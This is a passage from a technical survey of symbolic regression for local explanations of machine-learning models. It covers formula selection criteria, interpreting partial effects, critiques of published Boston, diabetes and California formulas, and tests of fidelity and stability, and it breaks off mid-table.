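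In *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) tested these criteria on seven known functions with added noise. For each function, they generated 100 altered formulas that fitted the 100 training points better than the true one, and checked whether each criterion could still find formulas that predicted well. MDL had the lowest or nearly the lowest test error among its top choices on six of the seven functions. Training error alone did worst on nearly all of them.

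*Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming* (Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria, including PySR's score, on 20 real data sets. It found no criterion reliable on all 20 and describes PySR's score as often unstable.

Both studies tested how well formulas predict new data, and Soltani and colleagues supplied most of their criteria with the true size of the noise. A deterministic model has no noise, so the user has to supply a number, and the error tolerance is a natural choice. With a tolerance σ, the BIC becomes, apart from a constant,

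$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2 + p\ln n$$

where p is the number of constants in the formula. For the spiral front with σ = 0.1, and treating the 10,050 samples as equally weighted, this gives 589 for the constant, 18 for the threshold and 37 for the selected formula. The lowest value wins, so the BIC picks the threshold. Without a fixed σ, the zero-loss formula would win automatically, as it does under PySR's score.

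A user can also show several formulas, and PySR can print any selection from the front as a table. For the spiral, the constant and the threshold show that the class rarely changes near the point, and where it does change. For the sums, showing x₀ + x₁ next to the formula with complexity 10 would show that the model mostly adds correctly but makes mistakes near 69.

People can also abuse the freedom to choose any formula from the front. If two formulas for a credit decision have nearly the same error and only one contains the applicant's age, a lender could publish the one without it. Fixing the selection rule before the search and publishing the whole front with the chosen formula make this harder.

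### When the best formula is missing from the front

A selection rule can choose only from the formulas the search found. Fong and Motani (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, searched exhaustively for the best formula of each length on 34 data sets from SRBench, a standard benchmark. Their results give an absolute limit on how well any search program can do at the lengths they covered. Researchers usually compare search programs only with each other, which doesn't show how much better any program could do.

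Nobody can look up such a front for a local explanation, because every neighbourhood is a new data set. But the same method can work on a small scale. A computer can try all 54,432 nine-node trees built from +, ×, two variables and constants. If none of them meets the tolerance, the user can conclude that no formula of that size with those operators does, provided the program fitted the constants well. That is hard to guarantee, and Fong and Motani compared eight numerical methods for fitting constants as part of the same work.

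## Reading the formula

The reader of a local explanation wants to know which inputs matter near x\*, in which direction and by how much. They can work this out from the formula g with algebra and a little calculus. The answers describe only g, but a few queries to f can show whether they also hold for f.

### From a formula to statements

GPX's first formula for Boston house prices is a convenient example:

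$$g = \frac{x_{\text{ptratio}}^2 \; x_{\text{nox}}}{28.390}$$

Suppose x\* has 18 pupils per teacher and a nitric oxide concentration of 0.5. Prices in these data are in thousands of dollars, so g = 5.7 means an estimate of $5,700.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does g change with ptratio? | 2 × ptratio × nox / 28.39 | 0.63 per pupil |
| How fast does g change with nox? | ptratio² / 28.39 | 11.4 per unit |
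| How much does a change of one standard deviation matter? | slope × standard deviation | 1.37 for ptratio, 1.32 for nox |
| How much does the slope in nox depend on ptratio? | 2 × ptratio / 28.39 | 1.27 more per extra pupil |
| At what nox does g reach 7? | 7 × 28.39 / ptratio² | 0.61 |

The first two answers are *partial derivatives*, each the slope of g in one variable with the other held fixed. They aren't directly comparable because they are in different units. The slope for nitric oxides (nox) is 18 times as steep as the slope for pupils per teacher (ptratio), but a full unit of nox is about twice its range in the data. Multiplying each slope by the variable's standard deviation (2.16 for ptratio and 0.116 for nox) removes the difference in units, and the two effects are then almost equal. If the neighbourhood is much narrower than the data, the standard deviation within the neighbourhood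 is the better choice, because g may not hold over a larger step.

Differentiating the formula twice, once in each variable, gives the interaction. Because it isn't zero, the effect of nox depends on the number of pupils per teacher, so a statement about that effect has to mention that number.

Solving g for one input gives a threshold, which is often what the person affected by a decision wants to know. If the formula contains a comparison, such as "1 if x₀ > 5.84, else 0", the slopes are zero on both sides of the jump, so the useful quantity to report is the distance from x\* to the threshold.

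A variable can be missing from the formula because it hardly varied in the samples or because a correlated variable took its place. A variable can also appear in the formula and have no effect. One test is to fix the variable at its value in x\*, recompute g on the samples and compare the new error with the original. If the error barely rises, the explanation shouldn't mention the variable.

### Partial effects

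Economists and social scientists have long used partial derivatives to interpret regression models, under the name *partial effects*. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, treat them as a measure of feature importance:

$$\psi_j(g, x^*) = \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}\right|_{x = x^*}$$

For a variable that takes only whole values, such as the number of bedrooms, the change in the formula's output for a one-unit step replaces the derivative. Averaging the absolute slope over many inputs measures a variable's global importance. Averaging it over inputs near x\* is useful when x\* lies at a peak or a trough. For g = x² at 0, the partial effect is zero, but the average absolute slope over Gaussian samples around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 is about 1.6.

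Aldeia and de França trained ten kinds of regression model on data from 100 physics equations. They applied several importance measures to each model and to the true equation, and checked whether the results agreed. Formulas from two symbolic regression programs gave the results closest to those of the true equations under every measure except LIME. Partial effects were the fastest local measure, taking about a tenth of a second, compared with three or four seconds for LIME.

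In these tests the formula was the model itself, so its derivatives were exact. A local surrogate adds another source of error, because g can be close to f in value and still have different slopes. For example, the program Operon fitted one of the harder test functions in the same study with a typical error of only 0.01, but the partial effects pointed in a somewhat different direction from the true ones (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

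Another test function shows where derivatives stop being useful. It has five input variables, but only x affects the output:

$$6.87 + 11\cos(7.23x^3)$$

One program returned a sum of nine cosines that contained all five variables. At some points, the partial effect of x was zero while one or two irrelevant variables had large effects. Aldeia and de França correctly attribute this to the models' poor fit, but no method could have done well here, because near x = 10 the cosine completes a cycle every 0.003 units and the 1,000 training points are on average 0.06 apart. Even the exact derivative would be a poor explanation, because it changes sign hundreds of times between x = 9 and x = 10. For a function like this, the change in g over a step size the reader cares about is more informative than the slope.

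A partial effect also holds every other variable fixed, which real changes rarely do. Schnur and Chawla (2023), in *Information Fusion via Symbolic Regression*, fitted formulas for body fat percentage to the measurements of 2,403 American adults. (These formulas predict the world instead of imitating a model, but the calculus is the same.) For a woman with average measurements, the slope of their best formula in waist circumference is

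$$0.866 - 0.0053 \times \text{waist}$$

At a waist of 96 cm, an extra centimetre adds about 0.36 percentage points to the estimate. In the same formula, an extra kilogram of body weight lowers the estimate by about 0.29 points. That makes sense if waist, hips and arms stay the same, because the extra weight is then probably muscle. But a patient who reads that gaining weight lowers her estimated body fat will be misled, since her waist and hips are likely to grow as well. Estimating the effect of her weight gain requires changing all the measurements together by realistic amounts and evaluating the formula again.

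### Boston: a formula that gives the wrong prices

Ferreira and colleagues differentiate their Boston formula correctly, but they don't report what it predicts. The average price in the data is about 22.5, but g gives 5.7 for a fairly ordinary town. Even with both variables at their highest values (22 pupils per teacher and a concentration of 0.871), g reaches only 14.9, which is below more than three-quarters of the recorded prices. The formula could match the forest's estimates only among the cheapest homes.

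The slopes are also surprising, because across the whole dataset prices fall as either variable rises, with correlations of about −0.51 for ptratio and −0.43 for nox. A forest trained on these data would normally follow both trends. It could behave differently near one input, but somebody should check that it does before telling a decision-maker which variables raise the price.

Their second formula, for another input, is

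$$g = \frac{x_{\text{indus}}}{x_{\text{lstat}}} + x_{\text{ptratio}}$$

where indus measures the share of land used for industry and lstat the share of lower-status residents. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that ptratio has more influence here than near the first input. Whether this is true depends on what influence means. The slope in ptratio is 1 everywhere in the second formula and 0.63 in the first, at the values used above, which supports them. In relative terms the order reverses. A 1% rise in ptratio raises the first formula by 2% and the second by just under 1%.

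The second formula gives more believable prices, possibly by coincidence. Pupil–teacher ratios in the data run from 12.6 to 22, so ptratio alone is numerically close to a typical price. GPX can't tune constants, but if the samples lay so close to x\* that the forest's output barely changed, ptratio could have served as well as a constant. The term would then set the level of the estimate, and its slope would mean nothing. Comparing the error of g with that of the best constant on the same samples would test this, and unless g is clearly better, its slopes aren't worth interpreting.

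There are other possible causes:

- *Scaling.* If Ferreira and colleagues standardised both the inputs and the prices, putting raw values into the formula is a mistake. An output near zero would then mean an average price. The slope in ptratio would also depend on whether nox is above or below its average.
- *A misprint.* The formula may have lost a term or a constant on its way into the paper.
- *Poor locality.* One sampling variance for all 13 variables may have spread the samples far beyond realistic values of nox, where no short formula could follow the forest.

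The published account doesn't settle which of these is right, if any.

### Diabetes: a variable that does almost nothing

The formula for one patient's diabetes progression is

$$g = -67.934\,x_{S6} + x_{\text{bmi}} + 158.525$$

S6 is a blood serum measurement, usually described as blood sugar. Ferreira and colleagues read the formula as showing that lowering body mass index is relevant to reducing this patient's progression. The formula supports this reading because g rises with bmi.

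The size of the effect depends on the units. The software library scikit-learn, from which they took the data, by default centres each variable and scales it so that its squared values add up to 1. With 442 patients, one standard deviation is then 1/√442, or about 0.048. A change of that size has the following effects:

| Variable | Slope | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| bmi | 1 | 0.048 |
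| S6 | −67.934 | −3.2 |

Progression scores in the data run from 25 to 346, with a standard deviation of about 77. Moving from the lowest body mass index in the data to the highest would raise g by about 0.26. In practice, the formula is a constant of about 158 with a small correction for S6. The sign of that correction is unexpected, because progression tends to rise with blood sugar in these data.

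Ferreira and colleagues don't mention scaling the inputs, but if the printed formula is correct, they almost certainly did. Blood sugar averages about 91 in its original units, so without scaling g would be around −6,000, which makes little sense.

This doesn't show that body mass index is unimportant to the forest. Across all patients, progression rises by about 45 points per standard deviation of body mass index. To reproduce that trend in scaled units, g would need a coefficient of about 950, far outside the range from which GPX drew its constants, so the search may have stopped before building one that large. A misprint is also possible, since the same passage gives the number of patients as 402. The samples may also have lain in a region where the forest's output hardly changed.

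All three causes would lead to the same mistake of treating a variable's presence in the formula as evidence that it matters. A better guide would have been to query the forest twice, once for this patient and once with the patient's body mass index raised by one standard deviation.

### Comparing formulas from different samples

Formulas fitted near two different inputs may show how the model's behaviour changes between them. This works only if the model's outputs determine each formula well, and the experiment on planetary orbits mentioned at the start shows how difficult that is to establish.

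Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits in ten million solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for two masses at distance r. Finally, they took five random samples of 1,000 predictions and ran PySR on each, with m₁, m₂ and r as the variables. These are the results, up to a constant factor:

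| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance altogether. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that averages the two most similar known cases, and fitted formulas to its predictions in the same way. PySR recovered the correct law from all five samples, so the search was capable of finding it.

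They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Their finding that its predictions don't follow Newton's law is well supported, but the claim that it constructs different laws is weaker. The five samples are random draws from the same test set, and the transformer did not change between them. If one fixed function yields five unrelated formulas on five similar samples, the most likely explanation is that none of the formulas describes it well.

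A cosine of a sine or a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so three of the five formulas can't vary by even a factor of two. In the simulated systems, orbits range from 0.3 to 42 times the size of Earth's, so 1/r² alone varies by a factor of almost 20,000. Either the transformer's predictions hardly varied or these formulas missed most of the variation. The fit error would show which, but Vafa and colleagues don't report it.

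They also tested a transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got the formula m₁/exp(r), which they again call nonsensical. It is the wrong law, but its partial derivatives with respect to m₁ and r have the right signs, so the force rises with m₁ and falls with distance. A reader who looked only at the form of the expression would miss this.

The available variables limit what any of these formulas can express. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) followed up the experiment on simpler orbits, with one planet and a fixed sun. They traced the original failure partly to converting coordinates into thousands of unrelated tokens and partly to the number of past positions the network receives. After correcting the token problem, they used linear probes to look for physical quantities inside the networks. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of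 internal values reproduces a given quantity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions apparently fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler did, while one given only two positions computes something close to Newton's force. The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately. A formula in masses and distance would describe an ellipse-fitting network badly even if the network were perfectly systematic, because the search would not have the ellipse's dimensions as inputs. Similarly, a formula in debt and income could look just as erratic for a credit model that relied mainly on the applicant's postcode, if the user had left postcode out of the search.

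Local explanations call for at least two searches at each point, on fresh samples, before comparing points. If the repeats agree but the points differ, the model probably behaves differently at the two points. The comparison is worthless if the repeats disagree as much as the points do. Comparing outputs and slopes is also better than comparing expressions, since different expressions can describe nearly the same surface. The two Boston formulas, for instance, give 5.7 and more than 18 for a town with 18 pupils per teacher and a nox of 0.5, so they can't both be right there.

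### How readable formulas are

Researchers usually measure a formula's readability by counting its nodes, which Aldeia and de França call a vague notion of interpretability. The first Boston formula and the diabetes formula have seven nodes each, and the second Boston formula has five, yet their inventors seem to have overestimated what they show. The expression cos(cos(exp(m₂))) has only four nodes, but few people could sketch its graph.

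Schnur and Chawla's body fat formulas are a clearer example. The researchers measured complexity by the number of connections in a diagram of the formula, and limited their best formula to the complexity of a linear model with the same nine inputs. Both have a complexity of 17. The linear model is a list of nine coefficients and a constant, while the formula is a nested product that expands to 24 terms, including one that multiplies arm circumference, height, waist circumference and sex. The formula explains 88% of the variance in new data, compared with 84% for the linear model. Although the two are equally complex by this measure, a doctor would find the formula harder to explain to a patient.

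Schnur and Chawla acknowledge that a formula's size is a poor guide to its meaning, and suggest other criteria, including *simulatability* (whether a person can work out the output by hand) and *modularity* (whether the formula splits into parts that make sense separately). They split their own formula into two parts and plot one against the other, which shows a clear difference between men and women. However, the parts have no obvious physical meaning, so it's doubtful whether this makes the formula easier to understand.

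A measure of readability can also be learned from people. In 2020, Marco Virgolin and colleagues surveyed people online about formulas and fitted a score to their answers. The score falls slightly with each extra node, much more with each operation outside ordinary arithmetic, such as a sine, and further still when such operations are nested. It matches the examples above better than a node count does. But a score of this kind can't account for whether the reader knows what the variables mean or what units they are in, both of which caused trouble in the diabetes case.

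The more important comparison is between formulas and the lists of coefficients that LIME produces. None of these researchers ran an experiment that gave each to different people and asked them to predict how the model's output would change. Schnur and Chawla chose heuristic measures over surveys, and Ferreira and colleagues tested how well GPX imitates models but not how well people understand its explanations. The claim that people understand a local formula better than a list of coefficients is therefore plausible for very short formulas but unproven in general.

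Long formulas can need an explanation of their own. In Aldeia and de França's tests on physics equations, the median formula had 50 nodes with one program and 100 with the other. *Explaining Symbolic Regression Predictions* (Miranda Filho, Lacerda and Pappa, 2020) proposed Explanation by Local Approximation (ELA) for such cases. ELA fits a linear regression to the data points nearest to the input being explained and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

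ELA is similar to LIME but uses real neighbours instead of random samples, so it needs enough data nearby. Aldeia and de França tested whether each method's importance values could predict how the output changes after a small change in the inputs. ELA was the only method that did worse than random values, which they attribute to a lack of suitable neighbours.

ELA makes sense if the formula is the model in use. If the formula is itself a local surrogate, a linear explanation of it is an approximation of an approximation. In that case, it is better to choose a shorter formula from the front or fit the linear explanation to f directly.

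### Putting a formula into words

Many readers would prefer a sentence to an equation, and a language model can write one in seconds. It may also round a coefficient or omit an interaction. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, built a loop that catches such errors:

1. One language model receives the formula and describes it in words. The first description covers only the overall trend.
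2. A second language model reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the formula.
3. A program evaluates both formulas at 200 random inputs. The description passes if the largest difference is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the target variable.
4. If it fails, the first model writes a more detailed description. There are five levels, and the last goes through the formula term by term.

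Both language models were versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Of 250 runs on five data sets, 84.0% produced a description that passed. The rate was 100% for the three-node formula x₁x₂ and 62% for formulas of 12 to 17 nodes from the hardest data set. Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28. On four of the five data sets, the amount of detail needed varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas, so the language models caused much of the difficulty. An average run took about five minutes on an ordinary computer.

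Most successful descriptions passed at the second level, which calls for only the individual terms and the direction of each effect. Directions alone aren't enough to reconstruct a formula to within 2%, so these descriptions must usually have included the constants too. A text that only puts the equation into words would pass every time. The test therefore catches wrong descriptions but can't identify those that help a reader. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave the question of helpfulness to a future study with people.

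A formula can also pass without fitting the data well. On one data set, 90% of the runs passed even though the formulas explained only 12% to 30% of the variance. In a local explanation, then, an accurate description of the formula g can be false of the model f.

Two changes would adapt the loop to local formulas. The 200 test inputs should come from the neighbourhood of x\*, since the formula may give absurd values elsewhere, and the description should state how far from x\* it applies. A comparison with f's outputs at the same inputs would show whether the description also fits the model.

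## Testing whether the formula is faithful and stable

A formula can closely match f on the samples used to fit it and still describe f wrongly. The tests below check for this in order. The two that refit the formula need new searches, while the others need only more queries to f. Agreement with another explanation method is not used as a test because, as *GRANITE* (2026) points out, these methods often contradict each other on the same model.

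### Error on fresh samples

The user draws new samples in the same way as the first set, queries f at each of them, and computes the weighted R²:

$$R^2_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2}, \qquad \bar f = \frac{\sum_i w_i f(z_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here wᵢ is the kernel weight of sample zᵢ, or 1 if the sampling is already concentrated around x\*. The score is 1 if g matches f on every sample with nonzero weight, 0 if g does no better than the constant f̄, and negative if it does worse.

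If the score is high on the original samples and low on the fresh ones, the search has overfitted, and a shorter formula or more samples may help. A negative score can also occur when only the level or scale of g is wrong. For example, if f has a standard deviation of 1 and g is too high by 2 everywhere, R² is 1 − 4/1 = −3, although every slope of g is right. Fitting a and b in a + b·g to the original samples tests for this.

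R² should come with the error in the units of f's output. Tan and colleagues scored their formulas on 500 fresh points each. For two of their California house-price explanations, the weighted mean squared errors were 0.19 and 0.22 in standardised units, which means a typical error of roughly $50,000 in both cases. Yet the R² values were 0.21 and 0.81, because the network's output had about five times as much variance around the second point.

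### Agreement at the point itself

The gap between f(x\*) and g(x\*) should be no larger than the typical error in the neighbourhood. If it is larger, the formula explains a prediction the model didn't make. Adding x\* to the samples with a large weight usually closes the gap. Adding the constant f(x\*) − g(x\*) to the formula closes it exactly but can raise the error elsewhere, so the first test needs repeating.

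A formula that matches the network at one point may not match it nearby. For one applicant in the German credit data, Tan and colleagues' formula matched the network's probability almost perfectly, yet it gave the same class as the network on only 5% of the surrounding samples by weight. For one person in the census data, the formula gave the same class as the network on all the surrounding samples, but at the point itself it seems to have given a probability of about 0.51 where the network was nearly certain.

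### A linear model on the same samples

The baseline is a weighted linear model, fitted by least squares to the same samples as the formula and scored on the same fresh points. The share of the linear model's error that the formula removes is

$$1 - \frac{\text{error of } g}{\text{error of the linear model}}$$

If this share is close to zero, the linear model is the better explanation because it is easier to read.

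The standard LIME library doesn't provide this baseline, because it draws its samples from the whole data set. A strongly negative R² for the linear model is a warning sign. A least-squares fit with a constant term can't score below zero on its own samples, and on fresh samples from the same neighbourhood it should score only slightly below zero at worst. A score of −10 means that the samples were far too few or came from a different neighbourhood.

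### Slopes and finite steps

The reader will use the formula to say how the output changes with each variable, so this needs its own test. For each variable j, the user computes

$$\frac{f(x^*+he_j)-f(x^*-he_j)}{2h}$$

and the same quantity for g, with the same step h. If the values of f and g differ by at most ε at these points, the two results differ by at most ε/h. With ε = 0.1, a step of 1 limits the disagreement to 0.1, while a step of 0.01 allows a disagreement of 10. A good fit therefore guarantees good effects only for steps that are large compared with the error. The right h is a change that the reader cares about, and on a random forest it has to be wide enough to cross several of the forest's jumps.

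The formula fails if, for example, an effect has the wrong sign or is several times too large. *Cosine similarity* summarises the comparison over all variables. It treats the two lists of effects as vectors and divides their dot product by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores the vectors' lengths, so the sizes of the effects need a separate check. Variables in different units need rescaling before it is calculated.

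Value and slope can fail separately. In the tests by Aldeia and de França, one symbolic regression program, ITEA, fitted the function

$$\frac{10}{5+\sum_{i=1}^{5}(x_i-3)^2}$$

so badly that its formula did worse on test data than a constant. Its slopes still had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the true ones, perhaps because the function has a single peak and a formula with the peak in roughly the right place slopes in roughly the right directions.

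*Infidelity* is a related measure that moves all the variables at once. It takes a list of importances ψ and random steps p, and averages the squared error of the predicted change:

$$\text{INFD} = E_p\Bigl[\bigl(p^{\top}\psi - (f(x^*)-f(x^*-p))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the exact slopes are 3 and 2. The step p changes f by 3p₁ + 2p₂ − p₁p₂, so even these slopes have an infidelity of s⁴ if each part of the step has standard deviation s. The measure penalises a correct gradient because f is curved. For a formula g, replacing p·ψ with g(x\*) − g(x\*−p) avoids this penalty, and the formula x₁x₂ then scores zero.

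### A formula that goes to infinity

One of Tan and colleagues' California formulas, the one with an R² of 0.81, is

$$3.00\left(\frac{1}{x_5}+\frac{1}{x_2}\right)+\bigl((-\epsilon x_7-0.35)\,x_6+3.35\bigr)x_0-3.37+\frac{1}{x_6-2.27x_0}$$

where ε is a small constant. The last term has a *pole*, a place where its denominator is zero and its value goes to infinity. Finding out whether the pole matters requires knowing what x₀ and x₆ are.

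The variables appear only as numbers. In scikit-learn's version of these data, x₀ is the median income of a district in tens of thousands of dollars, x₅ is the average number of people per household, x₆ is latitude and x₇ is longitude. Another formula from the same set supports this reading:

$$\frac{16.22\,x_6}{x_7+79.84}+\frac{x_0}{x_5}+13.07$$

The formula almost certainly takes raw inputs. For a Los Angeles district at latitude 34 and longitude −118, with an income of 3.9 and three people per household, it gives a price of about −0.1. Prices are in standardised units, so this is close to the average. If the inputs were standardised too, the formula would typically give about 13, or 13 standard deviations above the average.

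At latitude 34, the denominator is zero when the income is 34/2.27, or about 15. The highest income in these data is 15.0001, so the pole lies at the edge of the income range.

| Median income | Value of the last term at latitude 34 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 0.45 |
| 14.9 | 5.6 |
| 15.0001 | −20 |

The coefficient 2.27 is rounded, so the pole could be between about 14.95 and 15.01, and the last two values are only rough. The term is harmless for districts with ordinary incomes, but it adds or subtracts several standard deviations of price for the richest ones. Some of the richest parts of Los Angeles lie close to latitude 34.

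The R² looked fine despite the pole because samples rarely land near it, and any that do may have little weight. In theory, the formula's expected squared error under Gaussian sampling is infinite, because 1/u² has an infinite average when u can take values around zero. If even one of the 500 samples landed close enough to the pole, it would ruin the score.

The user can check for poles by evaluating every denominator over the range of inputs for which the formula will be used and looking for a change of sign. If the denominator is linear, its extremes are at the corners of the range. For incomes from 12 to 15 and latitudes from 33.5 to 34.5, the denominator runs from −0.55 to 7.26, so the formula has a pole within that range. The arguments of logarithms and square roots need the same check. If there is a pole, the user can choose another formula from the Pareto front or state the range in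 which this one holds.

### Refits with new seeds and new samples

Rerunning the search on the same samples with a different random seed shows how much the result varies because of randomness in the search. Rerunning it on new samples adds the variation due to sampling. Five runs of each kind are enough to expose serious instability.

The written form is the least reliable thing to compare. Take these three formulas near x = 1:

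$$\frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \sqrt{x}, \qquad \frac{2x}{x+1}$$

The formulas (1 + x)/2, √x and 2x/(1 + x) all have a slope of ½ at x = 1, and they differ by at most about 0.011 for x between 0.8 and 1.2. A search could return any of them, so finding √x is not evidence that the model computes a square root. The formulas are interchangeable only within this neighbourhood. At x = 9, they give 5, 3 and 1.8.

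It is better to compare the refits' predictions on one shared set of fresh samples, and then their finite-step effects at x\*. If both agree, the explanation is stable even if the expressions look unrelated. If only the predictions agree, the formula can be used to approximate f but can't support statements about individual variables. This often happens when two variables rise and fall together.

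The *Jaccard index* measures how much the refits overlap in the variables they pick. It is the number of variables that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one formula relies mainly on income and latitude and another on income and household size, the index is 1/3.

*Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (2026) proposes estimating a variable's local importance over the whole set of near-optimal models instead of the single best one. A user of symbolic regression can do the same by keeping every refit whose error is within the tolerance and reporting the range of each effect. A slope that ranges from 0.40 to 0.50 across the refits is worth reporting, but one that ranges from −0.2 to 1.1 isn't.

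The settings have to stay fixed between refits. SymTorch's source code draws 100 synthetic samples by default, although its documentation lists zero, so it is safer to set the number explicitly. SLIME also uses the same real neighbours in every refit at a given point. If they dominate the fit, the refits will agree largely because they share data. Drawing the neighbours at random with replacement, so that some drop out each time, is a better test of stability.

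A stable formula is not necessarily faithful, since an explainer that always returned the constant 5 would be perfectly stable. In image classification, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues confirmed in *Reproducibility Study of ’SLICE’* that a stabilised version of LIME gives more consistent explanations than the original. However, the original's explanations often overlapped better with the outline of the object in the picture. This overlap is an imperfect measure of fidelity, because a classifier may be using the background.

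### Refits at nearby points

If x\* moves slightly and f hardly changes, the explanation should hardly change either. Aldeia and de França measure this *stability* as the average squared distance between the explanation ψ at x\* and the explanations at neighbouring points x′:

$$S = E_{x'}\,\bigl\lVert \psi(x^*)-\psi(x')\bigr\rVert^2, \qquad x' \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(x^*,\ \lambda\,\mathrm{cov}(X)\bigr)$$

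Here cov(X) is the covariance matrix of the data. With their setting of λ = 0.001, each variable moves by about 3% of its standard deviation.

Lower values are better, but a good explanation won't always score zero, because its slopes should change as much as f's do. For f = x₁x₂, the exact slopes are x₂ and x₁, which change as the point moves. If each variable moves by a standard deviation of s, the exact slopes score 2s². The right comparison is therefore with the finite differences of f at x′. A formula fails if its effects jump between two points where those of f don't.

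A full refit at two or three nearby points, each about half the neighbourhood's radius from x\*, is usually enough. Dozens of points would require too many searches. The formula fitted at each nearby point x′ should give nearly the same outputs as the formula fitted at x\* on the samples that lie in both neighbourhoods.

### Whether f uses the variables in the formula

Fixing a variable inside g shows whether g depends on it. The last test does the same to f. For each variable j, the user takes the fresh samples, shuffles the values of that variable among them, queries f again, and averages the squared change in output:

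$$D_j(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(z_i)-f(z_i^{(j)})\bigr)^2$$

where zᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is sample i with the shuffled value. The same calculation with g in place of f gives the amount of change the formula predicts. For f = x₁x₂ around (2, 3) with s = 1, the expected values are 20 for x₁ and 10 for x₂.

The formula g can fail in two ways. It can include a variable for which D(f) is close to zero, which means the search has fitted a coincidence in the samples. It can also leave out a variable for which D(f) is large, and so miss an effect. The second failure is easy to overlook unless the test covers all the variables, not just those in the formula.

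Shuffling, like independent noise, can produce unrealistic inputs. Replacing a variable with zero, a common form of deletion test, is often worse. In the raw California data, for example, setting latitude to zero would place a house on the equator. Using replacement values from real neighbours is safer.

### How explanation methods did on the Feynman equations

Aldeia and de França used most of these measures in tests where the right answer was known. They took physics equations from the Feynman benchmark, a collection of formulas for testing symbolic regression. For each equation, they generated 1,000 training points and 30 test points without noise, and they ran each randomized model 30 times. They used a method that assigns importance at random as the lower limit.

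They measured robustness by stability, infidelity and a Jaccard index for the most important variable. They measured quality by comparing the explanation of the model with that of the true equation, using cosine similarity and squared error.

- *Partial effects and SHAP* were the most robust overall. The most important variable rarely changed between neighbouring points, and SHAP had the smaller errors on black-box models.
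- *Integrated gradients*, which adds up the slopes along a path from a reference input to x\*, did worse than random importance on stability for tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models, whose outputs change in steps.
- *LIME* changed its most important variable more often than the better methods, though less often than random importance. Its error was about the same whichever model it explained, which suggests that much of the error came from LIME itself.

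The cosine similarities are less impressive than they look. For global importance, nearly all the methods scored 0.98 or higher, but random importance scored between 0.80 and 0.90, because unsigned importances all point in broadly the same direction. For example, if two lists each give three variables the scores 1, 2 and 3 in a random order, their average cosine similarity is 12/14, or 0.86. Papers that report this measure should include the random score.

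The benchmark also supports comparing formulas by their effects rather than their expressions. At least one of the two symbolic regression programs recovered the exact equation in about 42% of cases, and both did in only 7%, but their formulas still gave nearly correct importances on most of the equations. Local surrogates may not do as well, since the formulas in these tests were the models themselves.

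### Credit for variables that don't matter locally

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, describe a fault that more samples can't cure. Their simplest example has six independent variables, each uniform between −1 and 1:

$$f = \begin{cases} x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ x_3+x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0\end{cases}$$

At a point with x₆ = 0.5, the model uses only x₃ and x₄, so small changes in x₁ have no effect. Local Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, can provably still give x₁ credit.

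That credit is the Shapley value of x₁, which is the change in the expected output when x₁ becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the variables could become known. If x₁ comes before x₆, the expected output changes by x₁/2, because x₆ could still fall on either side. If x₆ comes first, learning x₁ changes nothing, so the average is x₁/4. The same calculation gives 3x₃/4 for x₃, which the model does use.

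In the experiment, Amoukou and Brunel left out x₆ and checked whether each method's two highest-ranked variables were the two in use. LIME was right 53% of the time and local Shapley values 41%. Picking two of the remaining five variables at random would be right 40% of the time. Ranking by the exact values above would be right about 80% of the time, so most of the Shapley values' poor result presumably comes from estimation or some other detail of the experiment rather than the fault in the theorem.

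Crediting x₁ is also not clearly a fault. Someone who asks why this prediction differs from the average might reasonably count x₁, since it would have mattered with a different x₆. But a local formula is supposed to show what would change the output from here, and for that question crediting x₁ is wrong.

LIME's error instead comes from fitting one linear model to samples on both sides of the switch. If a share p of the sample weight lies on the same side as x\*, the fit gives x₃ a slope of p and x₁ a slope of 1 − p. When the samples come from the whole data set, p is close to ½, so the ranking of x₁ and x₃ depends on sampling noise.

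A symbolic surrogate avoids this problem only under certain conditions. If every sample has x₆ > 0, f equals x₃ + x₄, and linear and symbolic regression will both recover it. If the samples cover the whole range, the result depends on which operators the formula can use. The table gives the best possible fit of each kind, evaluated at x₆ = 0.5.

| Surrogate | R² | Slope in x₃ (used) | Slope in x₁ (not used) |
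|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
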